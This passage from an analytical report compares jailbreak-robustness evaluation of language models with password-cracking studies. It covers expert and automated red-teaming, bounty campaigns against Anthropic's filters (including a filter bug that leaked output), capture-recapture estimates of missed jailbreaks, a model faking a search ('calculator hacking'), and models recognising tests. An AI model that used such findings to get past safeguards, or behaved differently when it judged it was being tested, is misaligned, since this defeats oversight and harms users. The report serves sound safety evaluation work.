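The correlation is based on ten model-domain pairs, which aren't independent because there are only two models. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 0.98. In the modelled costs, the four domains other than biology were all cheaper to break on Grok than on Gemini, and biology was the most expensive on both. If the success rates followed the same order, someone who knew only those facts and guessed the rest would get a correlation of about 0.87 on average. The agreement between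 random search and the expert therefore mostly reflects large differences that almost any reasonable test would find.

Agreement was also more likely here because the random variants and the expert's came from the same 67 building blocks, and the researchers tested them on the same requests with the same judge. KoreLogic, by contrast, used private rules that the researchers didn't have.

The expert also had to cover all 23 strategies evenly, which prevented concentration on the best one, and didn't tailor the variants to any model. Neither sample included attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left these out because of their cost, although they say such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Unlike KoreLogic's analysts, FAR.AI's expert could not learn from results during the attack. Without these limits, the same person could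 probably have achieved much better results.

The early stages could also have discarded some universal jailbreaks by bad luck, but this is a minor problem. A variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 2.7% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of eight, and a far smaller chance of failing the second stage. However, every variant faced the same eight requests in a domain, so if those were unusually hard, many good variants would have failed together.

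The one clear failure of random search was in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model, where only the expert found universal jailbreaks. A developer who had relied on random search would have concluded that the biology safeguards were holding.

### Bounties and competitions

FAR.AI's expert chose every attack in advance, whereas participants in bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, can learn as they go. In some of these programmes, participants have spent thousands of hours.

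*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for breaking filters that Anthropic had built around its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

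None of the 113 reports obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. At full detail, no report obtained more than five answers, and no participant obtained more than six across all their reports. At half detail, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

That result applies to a system no company would release, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The scoring also affected what participants did. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading method without really defeating the filters. Participants could earn their reward with half the full detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

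One report did appear to show success on all ten questions. The researchers traced this to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a response, and they didn't count it. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the filter, but an attacker can exploit a bug as easily as a weak filter, so a campaign meant to predict the safety of a whole deployed system should count such cases.

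Sharma and colleagues also ran an automated test of a later version that refused far fewer ordinary requests. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%, and no single method in the test got answers to all ten questions. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to pass eight levels of a demonstration system. The Decoder reported that one person passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent around 3,700 hours. Four of 339 active participants eventually passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to a web summary titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

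The comparison is loose because the automated test and the public challenge used different sets of questions and perhaps different versions of the filters. Still, it shows that prepared attacks can succeed less than 5% of the time even when people can find a universal jailbreak in less than a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four more campaigns, each against a different set of filters. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

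| Filters | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the production filters the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to show this reliably. If the production filters had been no better than the two-stage ones, there would have been an almost 50% chance of seeing at most one high-risk jailbreak in a campaign of 198,000 queries. Even if they had been as weak as the earlier generation, the chance would have been about 12%. Between campaigns, Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the model behind the filters, any of which could have affected the results.

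Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filters in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone hoping to treat an expert campaign as ground truth, because it shows that one group can miss what another finds. It also blurs the line between human and automated attacks, since the strongest attackers in this case were people with good software, like KoreLogic's analysts.

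Campaign reports often give the time that successful attackers needed, which can understate the average effort per success. The one high-risk jailbreak against the production filters took its finder 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours, or 58 times as long. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who gave up. An average guess number that covered only cracked passwords would be far too low for the same reason. Even the 1,736-hour figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single success.

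The same caution applies to the times Davies gives for the UK AI Security Institute's experts. They needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These averages are easier to interpret than Anthropic's, though, because the experts eventually broke every system they tested, so no failed campaigns were left out.

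**Public competitions.** The security company Gray Swan has the largest collection of human attempts. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 challenge, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The company has put up another $300,000 for attacks on models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

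Even the lowest of those rates is about 600 times the rate of high-risk jailbreaks against Anthropic's production filters. This doesn't mean that GPT-6.1 Terra is 600 times easier to break, because Anthropic counted only jailbreaks that worked on most of its questions, while Gray Swan counts individual breaks.

Attackers also differed widely in Gray Swan's data. In one set of results covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times. Only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. A company that hired one tester at random from this group would usually have found nothing. Results from a single expert, as in the FAR.AI study, or a single firm, as in the password study, are therefore a risky basis for claims about experts in general.

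Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions in its automated benchmarks. That should make the benchmarks more realistic, much as KoreLogic's published password-cracking rules improved John the Ripper. But if a model's benchmark score then matched its results in a competition, that would be partly because the benchmark included attacks from earlier competitions. A fair check would need human attackers who hadn't contributed to the benchmark.

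Bounties and competitions also miss people who keep their discoveries to themselves. Gleave points out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies often exclude jailbreaks from their normal channels for reporting security flaws, and that looking for jailbreaks can violate a developer's usage policies. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a minimum for the number people have found.

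### Could several automated attacks stand in for an expert?

In the password study, no single program matched KoreLogic, but Min_auto, which takes the best result from four programs, kept up with it for most of the campaign. An equivalent test for jailbreaks would compare several different automated attacks with a group of experts on the same model and requests, with equal budgets. The FAR.AI and Anthropic studies weren't designed for this comparison. FAR.AI's random variants all came from one toolkit, and Anthropic's automated test had no matching expert campaign.

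FAR.AI's results do allow a crude version. Instead of comparing success rates, a developer can check whether any of the 1,000 random variants was universal, much like checking whether any of several programs cracked a password. This check agreed with the expert's result for all four models on the leaderboard, with universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the other two. It was wrong for biology on Grok 4.3. Taking the best of many attacks evidently removes much of the gap between random search and the expert, but four models are too few to show that it is reliable.

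Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used a method closer to Min_auto, though without the experts. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four automated attacks that imitate human approaches. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful attack. Some attacks did clearly better than others on average, but two of the weaker ones did best against the more robust targets. A tester who picked one attack by its average result would have underestimated the risk to those targets.

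Their method would still give lower results than Min_auto, because they chose the best attack for each pair of models rather than for each request.

Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and co-authors as evidence that software can match people. In that study, the most capable language-model attackers performed about as well as experienced human testers. If one automated attacker can match the testers, the best of several should do at least as well on the same test. But matching people on one set of models and requests doesn't show that software can match them on others, particularly on systems with strong filters, where Anthropic's participants needed dozens of hours per success.

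The choice of attacks matters more than their number. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026), a separate test from the leaderboard, gives an extreme example. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and with up to 99.4% under one simple attack. Combining ten weak attacks would not have revealed this unless one of them was similar to the successful one.

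Combining attacks also gives the judge more chances to report a false success, so people would need to check the reported successes before comparing the combined result with an expert's. The tester would also have to count the attempts made by every attack, not just the best one.

### How quickly the results go out of date

AI companies replace their models every few months. The FAR.AI leaderboard covered the latest models in July 2026. By November, Gray Swan was already testing Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

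Panfilov and colleagues offer a way to predict how a fixed attacker will do against newer models. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that success depends on the gap between the attacker's score a and the target's score t:

gap = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t))

log(ASR/(1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

ASR here is the share of 50 harmful requests on which the best attack succeeds within 25 attempts. The constants come from the median trend across the target models, excluding a few early Llama models that were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores.

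To forecast how often human attackers would succeed, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula predicts a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80% and 11% against one that scores 95%. If the formula is right, the results of an expert campaign could greatly overstate the risk from a model only one or two generations later.

An estimated jailbreak success rate can become too low even if the target model hasn't changed. If attacker and target both score 80%, the predicted success rate is 31%. If a new attacker scores 90%, the predicted rate against the same target rises to 65%. A developer who keeps a model on the market should therefore repeat the test when much stronger attackers become available.

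The forecast for human attackers is the weakest part of the study. The study had no human participants, and an exam score is a poor measure of skill at breaking models. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, people also use what they discover in one request in later ones, while the attacks they tested started afresh each time.

There is also direct evidence against relying on capability alone. Davies found that benchmark results explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes improvements to engineering work on safeguards. The FAR.AI results fit that explanation better, because all four models on the leaderboard were their developers' flagships at the time, yet the cost of breaking them differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Davies's finding may be compatible with that of Panfilov and colleagues, who mostly used attackers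 weaker than the best targets, which gave capable targets a real advantage. The UK institute's experts broke every target, so the targets differed in how long their safeguards delayed the experts.

For a particular model, the formula is a poor substitute for a new test. Grok changed in ways that no one could have predicted from a single capability score. Timm and colleagues tested versions 4.3 and 4.5 two weeks apart, and the expert's universal biology jailbreaks fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

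Some weaknesses last much longer. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI test, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Automated scores can also change while the model stays the same. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a monthly security index, three Qwen3.5 models lost 11 to 18 points from one edition to the next in 2026. These are open-weight models whose weights don't change after release, so the most likely cause is a change in the test.

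Rerunning a campaign's saved attacks on each new version takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses that have survived. An old attack that still works shows that the weakness remains, but one that no longer works may fail only because the developer blocked that exact wording. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have patched the originals.

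## Evidence from real passwords and deployed models

In a staged campaign, someone chooses the requests and recruits the attackers. A developer can learn only from real use of the released model what share of the traffic comes from attackers, what they want and how persistent they are.

*SCARCE* (2026) estimates jailbreak rates for a whole deployment, and it has to treat the attackers' share of traffic as an adjustable assumption because no benchmark can narrow it down. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time. If attackers account for 1 in 10,000 conversations, there will be one jailbreak per million conversations, but if they account for 1 in 100, there will be 100 per million.

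### The passwords of a whole university

Password researchers had a similar problem, because they mostly studied leaked passwords or ones people created for an experiment. Mazurek and colleagues checked these substitutes against real passwords from Carnegie Mellon University, which protected email, payroll, grades and health records. The university had 25,459 active accounts and required passwords to have at least eight characters, all four character types and no dictionary word.

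The researchers compared these passwords with two sets from online studies. One study copied the university's rules and website as closely as possible, and an earlier one had similar rules but a stricter dictionary check. They also compared them with passwords from five leaks, keeping only those that met the university's rules. Two of the leaks, from Stratfor and Gawker, contained only passwords that someone had already cracked.

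They simulated a PCFG attack of more than 10^14 guesses, first with public training data and then with 35,000 of the university's passwords added. The table shows the share of passwords guessed by the cutoff.

| Passwords | Public training data | University passwords added |
|---|---|---|
| University, active accounts | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| Study copying the university's rules | 47.5% | 54.1% |
| Earlier online study | 42.8% | 43.1% |
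| RockYou leak | 47.3% | 49.4% |
| CSDN leak | 42.5% | 42.2% |
| Yahoo leak | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| Stratfor leak, cracked passwords only | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Gawker leak, cracked passwords only | 79.1% | 73.3% |

Mazurek and colleagues concluded that carefully simulated passwords are an acceptable substitute for real ones, but that leaked passwords vary too much to be reliable. The evidence against the cracked-only leaks is very strong. The other leaks did only moderately worse than the studies, with a largest error of 9.0 percentage points compared with the studies' 5.6. RockYou was the closest match in the second column, although its passwords were on average about two characters longer than the university's. It may have done well partly because the guesser was trained on a large amount of RockYou data.

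A second test supports simulation more strongly. Adding 3,000 simulated passwords to the training data improved the guesser's performance on the real passwords about as much as adding 3,000 real ones did.

The simulated passwords matched the real ones less closely in smaller attacks. After 10^9 guesses, the attacker with university training data had guessed 11.5% of the simulated passwords but 6.4% of the real ones. This error was on the safe side because it overstated the attacker's success.

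This study simulated attacks on real users' passwords, so it doesn't show how many accounts criminals broke into, and it covered only one university. But it revealed differences between users that would be hard to find any other way. For example, at any point in the attack, a computer scientist's password was only 55% as likely to be guessed as a business school member's.

### Benchmark requests and real requests

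The equivalent check for jailbreaks would compare benchmark requests with the requests people make when they misuse models. Researchers have only partial evidence for this comparison because there is no large public collection of real attacks.

Kaur found that two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary user queries. If both closely resembled real attacks, they would also resemble each other, so at least one of them probably doesn't closely resemble real attacks. Public benchmarks are also small. *SCARCE* started from about 200 harmful behaviours and expanded them to about 2,000, which was still too few to represent the variety of a real deployment.

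*RICoTA* contains 609 prompts based on conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot posted on a forum. Users of such chatbots often try to start sexual conversations or "tame" the chatbot. These requests are very different from the weapons and hacking requests that FAR.AI tested, so a success rate for one kind is little help in estimating the other. The forum posts are also a biased sample, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to publish the conversation.

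Larger collections have a similar bias. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examines the complexity of jailbreaks in more than two million conversations, nearly half of them from the public WildChat collection. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats, and people with something to hide would probably have declined.

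Some published success rates come from real applications. SC Media reported that 20% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in a study of AI apps. A figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing how the investigators found the attempts. If they recognised failed attempts by the model's refusal but often missed successful ones, the true rate would be higher.

### Forecasts checked after release

Little data has been published on successful jailbreaks in real use, and the study closest to comparing predicted and observed rates covers misbehaviour more broadly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. A separate judge model checked the replacements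 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after release, checked the new model's responses to real users.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, including 700,000 from GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026. Nine of the 20 categories cover content that the model should have refused to produce. The table gives GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Simulation forecast | Challenging-prompts forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
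|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
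| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, are the closest thing here to a jailbreak benchmark. The researchers used three earlier models to convert test results into expected rates in real use. The mean log error over the nine categories is 0.17 for the simulation, 0.21 for the previous model's rate and 0.47 for the challenging prompts. Most of the challenging prompts' extra error comes from two categories, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. The simulation's forecasts were too low, which is the unsafe direction, in six of the nine categories.

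Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was better at detecting changes. Across three releases, 13 of the category rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while estimates from the challenging prompts were right about seven.

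The evidence that the simulation beats the challenging prompts is weaker than it appears from these figures. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. The simulation led in those forecasts, but chance alone could produce a lead that large about 13% of the time. They improved the simulation after the release but before looking at the results. The improved forecasts had a clear lead, which shrank when the researchers corrected an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts. They made that correction after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final comparison as confirmatory.

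The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

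Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than one might expect. This somewhat supports Jones and colleagues' assumption that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, at least for ordinary traffic and successive models. Attackers may change their requests much more when a new model blocks their old ones.

Another advantage of real conversations over tests is that models often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified as tests at least 98.9% of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations. The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, so a jailbreak test might be easier or harder to recognise. Password researchers don't have this problem,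 because a password is equally strong in a test and in a real attack.

Four features of the study limit what it can show about jailbreaks:

- It counts disallowed responses whether or not the user was trying to get one.
- It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, access through the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Careful attackers may prefer some of these.
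- It can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.
- The forecasts and the observed rates depend on the same judge. If it missed four out of five violations both before and after release, the forecast would look accurate and both rates would be five times too low.

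### Estimating the jailbreaks that nobody detected

A password file leaked in plain text contains every password, including the strong ones. A log of detected jailbreaks is more like the Stratfor and Gawker files, which contain only the passwords that were cracked. Those files make users' passwords look weaker than they are, but a log that omits undetected jailbreaks makes the model look safer than it is.

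Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's production filters on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the month ending January 1, 2026. The filters flagged 0.05% of queries. The team reported this figure mainly to show that the filters would rarely disturb ordinary users. It isn't a jailbreak rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been harmless and some jailbreaks may have gone undetected.

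Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch twice. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many jailbreaks two detectors missed. Suppose detector A finds 200 successful jailbreaks, detector B finds 150, and 50 of these are the same. Together they have found 300. B found 50 of A's 200, or a quarter. If B also finds a quarter of all jailbreaks, then its 150 are a quarter of the total:

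total ≈ (A's count × B's count) / found by both = (200 × 150) / 50 = 600

About 300 jailbreaks would therefore have escaped both detectors. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 594, with a 95% confidence interval of about 480 to 710.

That interval allows for chance but not for weaknesses that the detectors share. If there were another 600 jailbreaks that neither detector could recognise, the three counts and the estimate would be the same, but the true total would be 1,200. Smaller differences also make the estimate too low. If some jailbreaks are easy for both detectors and others are hard for both, the overlap is too large. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies the method to the logs of AI agents, points out that the method needs an assumption that the data can't test.

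The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two programs that searched for the same citations, one by label and one by name. Authors usually need only one of the two, so the programs tended to find different citations, which inflated the estimated total. False positives also inflate the estimate. If 50 of A's flags and 50 of B's were mistakes, with none in common, the corrected estimate would be (150 × 100) / 50 = 300, half the original. People should therefore confirm the flagged cases before applying the formula.

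Detectors that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same cases. Anthropic's system combines a probe, which reads the monitored model's internal activity, with a separate model that reads the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts by human testers, there was less agreement between the probe's scores and the separate model's than between the scores of two such models. But the probe and the separate model were trained on similar data, so they could still miss the same attacks.

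Anthropic's setup for these detectors also rules out a simple estimate. Anthropic explains that the probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second detector. The probe has therefore already flagged everything the second detector flags, so the formula returns the probe's own count. To get a useful estimate, Anthropic would have to run both detectors separately on the same random sample of traffic.

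Having people read a random sample of responses would avoid the need for independent detectors, but at 10 successful jailbreaks per 100,000 responses, they would have to read 10,000 on average to find one. Planting known jailbreaks in the traffic would show what share the detectors catch, but only for jailbreaks like the planted ones.

### Bans, patches and access to data

When an operator bans an attacker after ten attempts, researchers can't tell whether the eleventh would have worked. For passwords that hadn't been guessed by the cutoff, Mazurek and colleagues used methods from medical survival studies, which assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the chance of success. A fixed limit on guesses satisfies this assumption, but a ban may not, because operators are most likely to ban the attackers who seem closest to succeeding. An analysis that ignored this could underestimate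 the jailbreak rate.

Patches make average success rates misleading. If a jailbreak works for three days before the developer blocks it, its average over a 30-day month is a tenth of its rate during those three days. Changes other than patches matter too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI had also changed the models' instructions in the meantime.

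Privacy is the main obstacle for outside researchers, but Carnegie Mellon overcame it. After months of negotiation, the university's security staff reviewed the researchers' code and ran it on an isolated computer. The researchers never saw a password or a result for an individual account, and the head of information security checked everything they received. Under this arrangement, the researchers had to choose most of their analyses in advance, and they spent a long time fixing errors in code that they couldn't run on the real data themselves.

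This kind of arrangement can also benefit the organisation that holds the data. USENIX published an account of a later study at a university that had a record of every password its members had used over twenty years. The study identified at-risk accounts that attackers hadn't yet exploited, so the university could protect them.

An AI company could run outsiders' code on its logs in the same way, but jailbreaks would need an extra step. A program can compute a guess number without anyone reading the password, whereas someone has to read at least some conversations to measure a judge's errors. The company's own staff, or outsiders whom it trusts with private data, would have to do this. To check a forecast, outside researchers would need:

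- the number of conversations in the sample, how the company chose them and what it left out
- each detector's results on the same sample, with human confirmation of the successes
- the number of attempts by each attacker, with linked accounts counted together
- the dates of bans, patches and model changes
- a forecast registered before the company counted the outcomes.

Until companies release such data, outsiders can use public conversations as a rough substitute. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. For a given type of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models misbehaved less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts of jailbreak rates would probably be less accurate,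 because attackers' methods change quickly and the WildChat conversations come from people who had agreed to publication.
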